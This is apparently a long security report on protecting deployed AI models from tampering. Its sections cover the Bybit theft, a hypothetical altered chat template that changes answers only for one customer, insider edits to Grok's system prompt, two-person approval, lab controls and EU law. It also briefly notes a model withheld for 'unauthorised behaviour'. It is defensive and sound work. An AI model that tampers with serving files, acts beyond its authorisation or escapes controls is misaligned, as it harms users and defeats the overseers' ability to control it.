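Elastic's *Bit ByBit* compiled most of these dates from the investigators' reports. The exact time of the file replacement comes from Richardson's *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (2025), and the time of the theft comes from *RiskTagger* (2025). *RiskTagger* dates the AWS intrusion to 19 February, but Safe{Wallet}'s investigators, who had the logs, traced it to 5 February.

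According to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), the altered file first checked whose wallet the visitor was using, and for nearly everyone the site worked normally. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code replaced it with an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Once the signer had signed, the code restored the original details, so the next signer's page probably showed an ordinary transfer too. The signing devices could at best show the real instruction as data that people can't easily read.

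Sygnia, the security company that investigated the theft for Bybit, found that the code also worked for one other address, probably the attackers' own (The Block, *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, 2025). The attackers may have used that address for testing. Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's systems.

### Why multi-factor authentication did not stop the attackers

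Multi-factor authentication checks a user at login. AWS then issues temporary credentials, including a session token, which the user's software uses for every later request. AWS doesn't require the second factor again until the session expires. Malware on the laptop can copy the credentials, and the attacker can then use them from another computer without logging in.

Safe{Wallet} required reauthentication every 12 hours, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. A single stolen token therefore couldn't have lasted from 5 to 19 February. The attackers probably stole a new one when Developer1 logged in again, although Elastic mentions signs that they may have kept a foothold inside AWS. They also tried and failed to register their own authentication device to Developer1's account, which would have let them log in without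 depending on Developer1's sessions.

Shorter sessions would have made the attackers steal tokens more often, but malware can do that automatically. A stronger second factor, such as a physical security key, wouldn't have helped, because the stolen tokens came from Developer1's genuine login. Safe{Wallet} could have required a fresh confirmation for each change to the production files. The attackers would then have had to wait for Developer1 to make a real change, or trick Developer1 into confirming a false one. That is harder than reusing a token, but the trick might have worked, since Bybit's signers were deceived in much the same way.

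### The same attack on a model

Suppose a company keeps its approved models in cloud storage and a machine-learning engineer can write to that storage from an everyday laptop. An attacker who steals the engineer's session could study the files for two weeks and then replace the chat template. The new template could check the system prompt for one customer's name, as the JavaScript checked for Bybit's address, and change the answers only for that customer. Fogel and colleagues' template similarly reacted only to a trigger phrase.

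Timing the attack would be harder. A browser fetches a website's code when someone opens the page, whereas a GPU server normally reads a model once, when the serving software starts, and keeps it in memory. The attacker would have to wait for a restart or cause one. Restoring the clean file in storage would not remove the altered version from the server's memory, so the company would have longer to find it. A system prompt that the server reads for every request would be a more convenient target.

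Investigators could study the altered Safe{Wallet} file because the Wayback Machine, a public archive of websites, had saved a copy, and the signers' browsers had kept others. Nobody outside a company archives its private model registry, so the company has to keep every version of every file, and a log of who wrote each one, where an engineer's account can't delete them. Source code review can't replace these records because it misses changes made only to the deployed copy. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the website's source code, which is consistent with such a change.

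The three signatures didn't prevent the theft because every signer relied on the same tampered website. A manager who approves a model release on a web page faces a similar risk if an attacker can alter that page. The manager needs to see the file hashes through a system that the engineer's cloud session can't change.

There appears to be no public case of an attacker using a hijacked workstation to alter a company's model weights in production. Hugging Face, for example, found no tampering with public models after the July 2026 intrusion. Cryptocurrency is also a more obvious target for thieves, who can move it within minutes. But a company that never compares its production files with the approved ones could miss such an attack, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

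### Testing the workstation measures

Under ANSSI's rules, Developer1 would have kept the laptop for writing code and changed the production website only from a separate administration workstation. The table shows how five measures would have affected the attack.

| Measure | Effect on this attack | What the attackers could have tried instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No internet access on the workstation | Prevents it, if only that workstation can change production | Corrupting the release pipeline |
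| Approved software only | Probably prevents it on an administration workstation | Hiding malware in an approved tool |
| Separate administration account | Slows it, if the developer uses both accounts on one laptop | Waiting for the administration login |
| Source-address filtering in the cloud | Blocks the connections they made | Sending commands through the infected laptop |
| Integrity check at load time | Prevents it, if they can't change the expected hashes | Altering something the check doesn't cover |

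#### No internet access

Developer1 could not have downloaded the simulator to an isolated workstation, and malware that arrived another way could not have contacted the attackers' server. Developer1 would have reached AWS from the workstation through a jump host. The laptop's production access would also have had to be removed. Otherwise, Developer1 could have kept using AWS from the laptop because it was quicker, and the attack could have happened the same way.

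The attackers would still have controlled a development laptop, and they could have used it to attack the release pipeline. The security researcher adnanthekhan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, reviewed Safe{Wallet}'s public build files days after the theft and concluded that any of its developers could put a backdoor in a release. Development and production jobs used the same AWS role. The release job also restored files from a build cache, the weakness behind the Ultralytics attack. The researcher had no evidence that the thieves had used GitHub, and extra checks between the staging area and production might have stopped such an attack. Still, a company that isolates its workstations but leaves its pipeline in this condition has mostly shifted the risk to the pipeline.

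#### Approved software only

This rule might well have failed on a development machine. The malicious project involved Docker, a program for running containers that developers normally use. Elastic, a security software company, rebuilt the attack with similar malware samples, although investigators haven't established that all of them match what ran on Developer1's laptop. In this reconstruction, the simulator fetched real stock data until the attackers had their server send a configuration file instead, which ran code when a Python library opened it, much as a pickle file does. A trial run before approval could easily have revealed nothing wrong.

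Elastic also points out that Apple's monitoring system can't monitor activity inside a Docker container. Security software detects only Docker reading files, which is common on a developer's machine. On an administration workstation, neither Docker nor a stock simulator would need to be on the approved list.

#### A separate account

If Developer1 had used a separate account for administration, the tokens from everyday work might have been useless for changing the website. But if Developer1 had used both accounts on the same laptop, the attackers could have waited for an administration session and stolen that token too. The details of Developer1's AWS permissions are not public, so any estimate of how much a separate account would have delayed the attackers is conjecture. It is also not known how the laptop obtained and stored the tokens. The attackers made the investigation harder by deleting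 their malware and the laptop's command history.

#### Source-address filtering

The attackers used Developer1's AWS account through ExpressVPN, a commercial service that hides a user's real internet address. If AWS had accepted the account's requests only from the company's jump hosts, it would have refused these connections. The rule would have had to cover command-line requests as well as the web console, since stolen session credentials work without the console.

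The attackers could have responded by sending their commands through Developer1's laptop. If the filter allowed the laptop's address, or if the laptop could open a session on a jump host, filtering would only have slowed them down. Filtering works much better when the jump hosts accept connections only from administration workstations.

Even without a filter, an automatic alert on the operating system recorded in the AWS logs could have exposed the attackers on the first day. Their software identified itself as running on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, while Developer1 used a Mac. An alert for activity at unusual hours probably wouldn't have exposed them, because they matched their actions to Developer1's schedule.

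#### An integrity check at load time

A web page can list the expected hash of each script, and the browser refuses any script that doesn't match. Rivas and colleagues conclude that this check would have prevented the attack if the attackers could change only the JavaScript files. If they could also edit the page that listed the hashes, they could have replaced the hash too. Elastic notes that it is unclear whether the attackers overwrote a single file or rebuilt and uploaded the whole application.

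A company that runs its own models can make the check much stronger because it controls the servers that load the files. If its GPU servers get their list of approved hashes from the administration system, a stolen cloud session can't alter the list, and the servers will reject a changed template at the next restart.

#### Who can write to production

Limiting write access to production might have been the easiest protection. CryptoSlate reports that Safe{Wallet}'s security programme required several colleagues to review production changes, but it is unclear whether the whole programme was in place before the theft. Either way, someone who can write directly to production storage can bypass review. If only the release system can write there, an attacker with a stolen developer session must also get past the reviewers or compromise the release system.

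According to adnanthekhan, Safe{Wallet} began signing records of its builds on 26 February. These records help investigators recognise an official build, but an ordinary browser doesn't check them before running the site's code.

### The LastPass and Binance breaches

In 2022 attackers got into the password manager LastPass through the home computer of an engineer, one of four people with access to the keys for the company's cloud backups. LastPass disclosed the following year that the attackers had exploited a flaw in media software on the computer and installed a keylogger. They captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed multi-factor authentication, then opened the engineer's work vault and took the keys. They used the keys to copy backups of customer data, including encrypted password vaults.

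ANSSI's ban on personal devices (R8 in the administration guide) would have closed this route, because neither the media software nor the home computer would have been connected to the work vault. But a company-owned computer is not enough by itself. In September 2026, an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance downloaded a coding test for a fake job onto a company computer. The resulting theft, about $6.34 billion, is now the largest on record, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). The FBI blamed the group that had robbed Bybit.

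The Binance case is closer to a model deployment than the Bybit one. On 20 October the attackers used the infected computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one of them they found a token that let them deploy containers. Nine days later they deployed a container, ran a malicious script and gained access to the service that signs transfers. These findings come from Binance's initial report, which outside reviewers have not yet examined.

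Many AI companies also release their serving software in containers. With a similar token, an attacker could deploy a container that loads a different model or skips the signature check, without changing anything in the registry. Under ANSSI's design, the token would be kept in the administration system, where a computer engineers use to try out downloaded code could not access it.

Binance's security software didn't detect the malware, which the company called "zero-day". The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that the attackers had simply persuaded two employees to run malicious programs. Training staff to refuse such programs helps, but Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026 (The Block, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool*, 2026). A company facing that many attempts should expect one to succeed eventually and keep its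 deployment tokens off the computers most likely to be compromised.

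## Unapproved changes by insiders and two-person approval

The attackers who robbed Bybit and Binance first had to take over an engineer's computer. An employee who is allowed to change production systems can skip that step. The best-known examples involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Twice in 2025, xAI blamed an employee for changing Grok's system prompt without permission.

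### The changes to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, and it withdrew the instruction after several of them noticed it and posted about it on X. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025).

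The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours that day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok replied to questions on unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, xAI said that the new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had "circumvented" the company's review process. The employee could have written directly to the production system, used an administrator's right to skip the review, or persuaded a colleague to approve the change without reading it, and each of these would need a different remedy.

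The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. xAI later attributed this to the same change. If xAI is right, an instruction about one subject altered the answers on another. A reviewer who only reads a new prompt could easily miss such an effect, so the prompt also needs testing.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

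xAI did publish prompts, but not all of them. In July 2025, Grok began producing antisemitic replies, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line didn't appear anywhere in the published history. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested having each deployment publish its prompt automatically. Later that month, the company did publish a correction after Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025) linked to the new text, which told Grok to answer from independent analysis.

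In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited xAI with regularly publishing its system prompts, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. xAI may have stopped soon afterwards. A snapshot from the end of May 2026 of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's prompt repository, dated the last change to six months earlier. The evidence is weak because the page also describes the repository as actively updated. But xAI had moved from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.3 by then, and the prompt is unlikely to have stayed the same.

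Outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI added the checks or set up the monitoring team. xAI's programme for paying outside researchers to report flaws is little help, because it excludes model behaviour, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Stricter review would not necessarily have prevented the July trouble either, because an approval rule only stops people from acting alone, and a company can still agree on a bad instruction. xAI itself had just instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

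### What a secure workstation would have changed

A hardened workstation wouldn't have stopped the employee in May because, as ETSI warns, it is designed on the assumption that an authenticated user is trustworthy. It could still have reduced the number of employees able to make the change and made the logs a more reliable record of who made it.

Companies often place fewer restrictions on product teams editing prompts than on engineers replacing weights, since a prompt is just text that can be changed in seconds. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that this is why the most flagrant abuses so far have used the prompt. Retraining a model to behave differently takes weeks or months and involves more people.

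A prompt is a production artefact, and a company can hash it, sign it and release it through the same pipeline as the weights. The extra work is probably manageable. In November 2025, Anthropic's public record of prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps listed nine updates across five models. Reviewing nine changes would take a second person a few hours. Companies that revise prompts every day could group small edits into one release.

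### How two-person approval works

ANSSI's R10 requires approval for privileged operations but leaves open who gives it. Two-person approval fills this gap by requiring the agreement of someone other than the person who wants the change. For a new system prompt, it could work like this:

1. An engineer submits the complete new prompt with a reason for the change. The release server hashes it together with the chat template and settings that will run with it.
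2. The pipeline tests exactly those files. The tests include questions unrelated to the change, because the May prompt did its damage there.
3. A second person, who didn't help to write the change, compares the new text with the prompt now in production and reads the test results. They approve the hash from their own administration workstation, using a physical security key.
4. The release server checks that the two people are different and that the approval covers this hash, this service and production. It then signs the release.
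5. The production servers refuse any prompt without a release signature, including one that an administrator copies to them directly.

The second person should approve a hash of the prompt, not just a name such as "support prompt, version 12", so that any line the engineer adds before the release invalidates the approval. The approval should also expire, perhaps after a day, so that nobody can use it months later when the service around the prompt has changed.

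The fifth step matters most in a case like Grok's because it closes the direct routes to production. Changing the two-person approval rule must also require two people, because an administrator who can switch it off alone can then make any other change alone.

Two-person approval also protects against stolen accounts. Suppose ten engineers can change production, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If an attacker needs only one account, the chance of getting it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the attacker needs two, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.6%.

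This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, but often they aren't. The LiteLLM attackers of October 2026 probably got all three engineers' tokens from the same logs, and at Binance one infected computer led to two more. If the two people keep their credentials on separate machines and use physical keys, the actual risk is much closer to the calculated 1.6%.

Two-person approval is weaker against pressure from senior managers. An engineer may find it hard to refuse a change that the chief executive wants urgently. A company can reduce this problem by choosing approvers from another team and letting them refuse without giving the requester a reason. It can't remove the problem, because senior managers choose the approvers.

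Neither of the two approvals should come from an AI agent, because whoever controls the agent's instructions could then supply both.

### Emergency access and its audit

At night, only one engineer may be available to fix a dangerous fault. If the approval rule prevents the fix, staff will find a way around the rule. The company can avoid most such conflicts by letting one person stop a service or return to an earlier approved version, and requiring two people only for something new. The earlier version's hash is already on the approved list, so the engineer adds nothing that a second person hasn't seen.

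OpenAI has built a fast stop of this kind, called Control Room, for its research systems. It can halt further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI put it in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. An insider could misuse such a stop to interrupt a service, but customers and colleagues would notice at once.

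Sometimes stopping the service or returning to an earlier approved version is not enough, for example when every approved version has the same flaw. The engineer then needs a break-glass account to bypass the second approval. ETSI requires an alert and an investigation after each use of such an account, and a company could add a four-hour time limit. If nobody approved the emergency change in that time, the servers would return to the last approved version or shut the service down. An insider who abused the account would have at most four hours, and the whole security team would have been alerted.

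An auditor compares the hashes that the production servers report loading with the record of approvals. Any hash without an approval is an unapproved change, whoever made it. In Grok's case, this comparison could have raised an alarm within minutes, without anyone having to judge whether the chatbot's answers were strange.

The auditor should also look for approvals given seconds after the request, for pairs of colleagues who always approve each other's work, and for emergency access that has become routine.

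Neither engineers nor approvers should be able to edit these records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends write-once storage, which prevents later changes, for records of what AI agents do during training. The same storage would suit records of release approvals.

### Anthropic's controls on access to weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-party rule that the company uses. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its security measures are meant to prevent the theft of model weights.

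An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person has to authorise the request when the employee makes it, and access expires automatically after a limited period. An attacker who takes over one account therefore can't reach the weights without a colleague seeing and authorising the request.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Large models take a long time to copy at low speeds, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. At a limit of 10 Mbit/s, copying the 140 GB model from the earlier example would take about 31 hours, and at 1 Mbit/s about 13 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

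Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on staff devices. It requires cryptographically signed changes to the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, as well as extra reviews of some changes, and it names a team responsible for the most sensitive parts. Claude helps review routine changes. This conflicts with Campus Cyber's advice on code review if Claude also wrote the code.

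The ASL-3 standard is not meant to withstand "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The label depends on access, not skill, so it covers the people who run the models. The two-party rule still makes it harder for them to abuse their access, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 measures would stop them. It also acknowledged that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

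These details date from May 2025, and Anthropic has since revised the policy behind them. Version 3.0 adds public security goals and regular risk reports, which outside experts review under certain conditions, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) focuses on whether a model is safe enough to give to more people. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

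During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Once staff start using a model, they can connect it to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on the controls around it. A model with these connections could itself alter the pipeline, so the move from research to staff use deserves as much care as the public release.

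Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026. The November account keeps both the advisory group and the committee but says only that they "may" review and oversee decisions, without specifying how many releases they examine.

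There is evidence that these reviews can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

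Outside testing has sometimes come after staff had begun using a model. The Future of Life Institute's summer index found that external safety tests of GPT-5.5 ended only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. That was before the November account. The tests came in time to inform the public release, but too late to protect the internal systems that staff had already connected to the model.

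OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, the rights an account holds all the time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Like Anthropic's temporary access, this reduces what both insiders and intruders can do day to day.

If reviewers approve a model and an engineer later changes its system prompt, their review no longer covers what customers receive. The approval should therefore include hashes of the prompt and settings the reviewers tested, and the release server should block any release that doesn't match the approval.

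### Theft and alteration need different controls

Laboratories have paid more public attention to stolen weights than to altered ones. One reason is a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute, that defined five levels of security for weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels gave companies and governments a shared scale for discussing how well a laboratory protects its models.

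In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic now cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against state-level attackers isn't currently possible and will require help from national security agencies. The company uses this to argue that it can't meet the highest security requirements alone.

RAND's scale measures how hard it is to steal a model's weights, so a laboratory could reach a high level on it and still let one employee rewrite a prompt alone. The table compares the effects of several controls.

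| Control | Against theft of weights | Against alteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong for large models | None, since a harmful prompt is small and travels inwards |
| Two-party authorisation for access to weights | Strong against a single account | Protects weights if it also covers writing; leaves prompts exposed |
| Approved software only on staff machines | Blocks much malware | Blocks much malware, but not an employee using approved tools |
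| Two-person approval of each release by hash | None | Strong, if servers reject everything else |
| Hash check when servers load files | None | Strong, if the approved list is safe |
| Safety review before each stage | None | Useful only if the reviewed files are the released ones |

A company that publishes its weights doesn't need to fear their theft, but it still has to protect the copies that serve its customers from alteration. A company with secret weights needs controls against both theft and alteration. If a company can introduce only one kind of control at first, the choice depends on the harm it fears most. A laboratory whose model could help someone build a weapon would start by preventing theft, while a bank that uses a public model to advise its customers would start by preventing alteration.

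### What outsiders can verify

Users discovered the February change because they could read Grok's prompt. Publishing prompts therefore deters some abuse, but readers have to trust that the published text is complete and current. Willison has reported that Anthropic's published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. They also don't cover developers' access to the model through the API. AI Futures Project adds that a company with a long-term plan to manipulate opinion could train the behaviour into the model's weights, where no published prompt would reveal it.

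In July 2026, Musk proposed a stronger check when he promised to publish all of X's code and invite independent reviewers to confirm that it matched what was running. Lautier, in *Elon Musk promet d'ouvrir tout le code de X*, was sceptical because Musk had twice promised regular updates to earlier releases of X's code and hadn't delivered them. The idea is still good, because published code or prompts are much more useful if someone outside the company can compare them with what is on the production servers.

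Outside evaluators have more access than the public, but companies set the terms. OpenAI lets them publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but they need its approval to publish results from before the release. Evaluators also test a particular version, and a new system prompt can make their findings out of date the next day.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside the company. Depending on their task, they can see source code, unfinished models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their announced tasks concern how models behave in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect bad behaviour. With similar access to production, an assessor could pick a few servers at random, hash the weights and prompts on them, and ask the company for the two approvals matching each hash.

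## What European law requires of administration systems

ANSSI's guides are only advice, so most companies can release models from an ordinary laptop without breaking any rule. But since 2018, French law has required some organisations to follow much of this advice, and EU law now applies looser versions of it to many more. These laws cover the servers and release tools that deliver a model, although lawmakers didn't write them for AI.

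### France's 2018 rules

NIS1, the first EU directive on network security, was adopted in 2016 and covered operators of essential services, such as energy suppliers and hospitals. France turned it into national law in February 2018, and an order that September set out the security rules. These rules apply to the systems an essential service depends on, which could include a hospital's patient records but not its staff newsletter.

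ANSSI's *Recommandations pour la protection des systèmes d'information essentiels* (2020) explains how to comply with the regulation and uses "doit" ("must") for measures that come directly from it. Under rule 11, administrators need separate accounts that they use only for administration, each with as few rights as possible. Rule 12, on the administration system, requires the operator to give administrators dedicated physical workstations, connect these to a physically separate network, and harden them. According to ANSSI, hardening includes blocking internet access.

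As an exception, an administrator may do other work on the same computer if technical or organisational reasons justify it and the operator isolates the two environments. The exception for accounts is narrower and applies only when there is a technical obstacle, such as a device that can't distinguish between users.

These rules did not apply to cloud companies, which NIS1 classed as digital service providers and allowed to choose the security measures they considered appropriate. A hospital with its own servers could therefore have stricter duties than a cloud provider.

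### The EU regulation for cloud and service providers

The second directive, NIS2, changed this in 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets NIS2's technical requirements for providers of cloud computing, data centres, managed services and managed security services. It also covers content delivery networks, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several kinds of internet infrastructure. AI developers aren't listed as a category, but a company that hosts models for customers may well count as a cloud or managed-service provider. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

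The rules on accounts closely resemble France's rule 11. Providers must create accounts for administration only, and these accounts may connect only to "system administration systems". Providers must use these systems only for administration and "separate logically such systems from application software" not used for administration. They must also separate the administration network from the operational network, and production systems from development and testing systems.

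The word "logically" makes this much weaker than ANSSI's advice. A provider could argue that two virtual machines on an engineer's laptop, one for email and one for releases, are logically separate. ANSSI's 2020 guide rejects this arrangement if both run on one ordinary operating system. The regulation's points on administration don't mention a workstation or forbid internet access. It is also unclear whether a laptop that opens a release tool in a browser is itself an administration system. If it is, the engineer can't read email on it, but if only the release server counts, the strictest rule doesn't apply to the laptop, even though it is the machine an attacker would most want to control.

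The regulation is more useful on changes to production. Providers must document every release, modification and configuration change, and test it in proportion to the risk. In an emergency they may skip the usual procedure, but must record the result of the change and why they skipped the procedure. A system prompt is arguably part of a service's configuration, so an undocumented overnight edit like the one to Grok's prompt would break the documentation rule at a company the regulation covers. The regulation also requires providers to separate duties when they assign access rights, but it doesn't require a second person to approve each release.

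The supply-chain rules mainly concern contracts with direct suppliers, so they are poorly suited to open-source AI. A volunteer who publishes a quantized model has no contract with the company that downloads it. The annex requires providers to check the integrity of security patches but has no comparable point specifically about model files.

Under the regulation, a provider too small to meet a requirement may use other measures that achieve the same purpose, such as closer monitoring. Some requirements apply only "where appropriate" or feasible, and a provider that decides not to apply one should document its reasons.

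### France's unfinished law

France should have adopted NIS2 into national law by 17 October 2024. The Senate passed a bill in March 2025, but it stalled in the National Assembly. The European Commission took France to the EU's Court of Justice on 8 July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *La transposition de NIS 2 entre dans sa phase finale* (2026).

The Assembly passed the bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). A joint committee then had to agree on a common text for both chambers to vote on. The implementing text comes after that vote, and Alliancy's *La menace n’attend pas* reports that ANSSI's director, Vincent Strubel, promised not to delay it. Boursorama's *Les députés adoptent le projet de loi cybersécurité* reports that he expects all the organisations concerned to comply fully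 by the end of 2028.

The EU regulation already applies to French cloud and service providers, because EU regulations take effect without a national law. But it sets no fines, which NIS2 leaves to each country. Until the bill becomes law, a French provider whose staff read email on its administration machines breaks the regulation but doesn't risk a NIS2 fine in France.

The bill would cover more than 18,000 organisations in 18 sectors, divided into "essential" and "important" entities mainly by size and sector. Fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher. ANSSI could also announce an attack itself or order the organisation to tell its users, according to Loupia (2026), in *Projet de loi NIS 2*. This could be useful after an attack on a model, since users can rarely tell that someone has altered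 it.

#### ANSSI's draft requirements

ANSSI's *Référentiel Cyber France* (2026), a working draft from March, contains 20 security objectives that a decree would make compulsory. ANSSI lists ways to meet each objective. These are generally optional, but an organisation that follows them can use this as evidence during an inspection.

Objective 11 requires all the organisations concerned to have dedicated administration accounts. Objective 19, which applies only to essential entities, requires administration workstations that conform to ANSSI's recommendations. The listed ways to comply include a physical computer used only for administration and a dedicated network with a physical link to each administered machine.

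| | France's 2018 rules, as ANSSI explains them | Regulation 2024/2690 | France's draft for essential entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | For administration only | For administration only | For administration only |
| Workstation | Dedicated physical computer | Not mentioned | Must conform to ANSSI's advice; a dedicated physical computer is the listed way |
| Internet access from it | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Covered only through ANSSI's advice |
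| Administration network | Physically separate | Separate, by any method | Separate; a physical link is the listed way |
| Main exception | Technical or organisational reasons, with isolation | Other suitable measures for small providers | Technical or operational reasons, with isolation |

Because objective 19 refers to ANSSI's recommendations, it would turn parts of a voluntary guide into a legal standard. ANSSI could tighten or relax that standard by publishing a new guide, without a new decree. This would make it easier to keep up with new attacks, but it would also give ANSSI, which inspects organisations, considerable power over what they must do.

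Under the exception, an essential entity that can't dedicate a physical computer to administration may follow ANSSI's alternative recommendations. These include even the weakest of the three designs ANSSI accepts, which is opening a remote office desktop from the administration machine.

An organisation can also hire an administration company that ANSSI has qualified. Under the previous draft, customers of such a company were presumed to meet most of the measures under objective 19. Under the March version, they can only present the contract as evidence, so inspectors have more freedom to conclude that the measures have not been met.

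The wording may spread beyond NIS2, since ANSSI's *ReCyF en pratique* states that the agency wants these requirements to become the basis of all French cybersecurity regulation.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use and adds rules for general-purpose models. Its cybersecurity requirements are much less specific about administration than France's rules.

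Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or sort emergency patients, to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". An intruder who replaces the weights or the chat template is clearly such a third party. A rogue employee fits the term less well, although the article's general requirement for an appropriate level of cybersecurity could still apply. The article also lists attacks specific to AI, including poisoning training data and tampering with pre-trained components.

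These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

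The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Their measures include multi-factor authentication, encryption of stored weights, limits on who can access the weights, controls on copying them to devices the company doesn't manage, and outside security reviews.

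The Code doesn't require a dedicated administration workstation. Its security commitment is mainly about theft and unauthorised access, so, like RAND's security levels, it does little to stop an employee acting alone from changing a system prompt. The commitment also stops applying to a model once its developer publishes the weights, which makes sense for theft but leaves protection against alteration to whoever hosts a copy.

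### A model hosted for hospitals

Suppose a French company with 120 employees and €15 million in turnover downloads an open-weight model, runs it on rented GPUs and sells it to hospitals under its own name. The service summarises patient records and sorts emergency patients by urgency. In the table, we assume that the company counts as a cloud or managed-service provider under NIS2.

| Organisation | Main texts | What they require |
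| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting company | Regulation 2024/2690 now; Article 15 from 2 December 2027 | Separate administration accounts and systems; a service that resists tampering |
| Cloud provider | Regulation 2024/2690 now | The same separation for its own systems |
| Large hospital | The 2018 rules, if it is a designated operator; the new French law once in force | Dedicated workstations, with exceptions |
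| Model's maker | Article 55, if the model has systemic risk | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure |

Article 15 applies to the hosting company because it sells a system for emergency triage, which the AI Act lists as high-risk. If it sold only the summaries, the service would probably not be high-risk on that ground. Software that helps with diagnosis can also count as a medical device, and French law requires certification for hosting patient data, so the company would have to check those rules separately.

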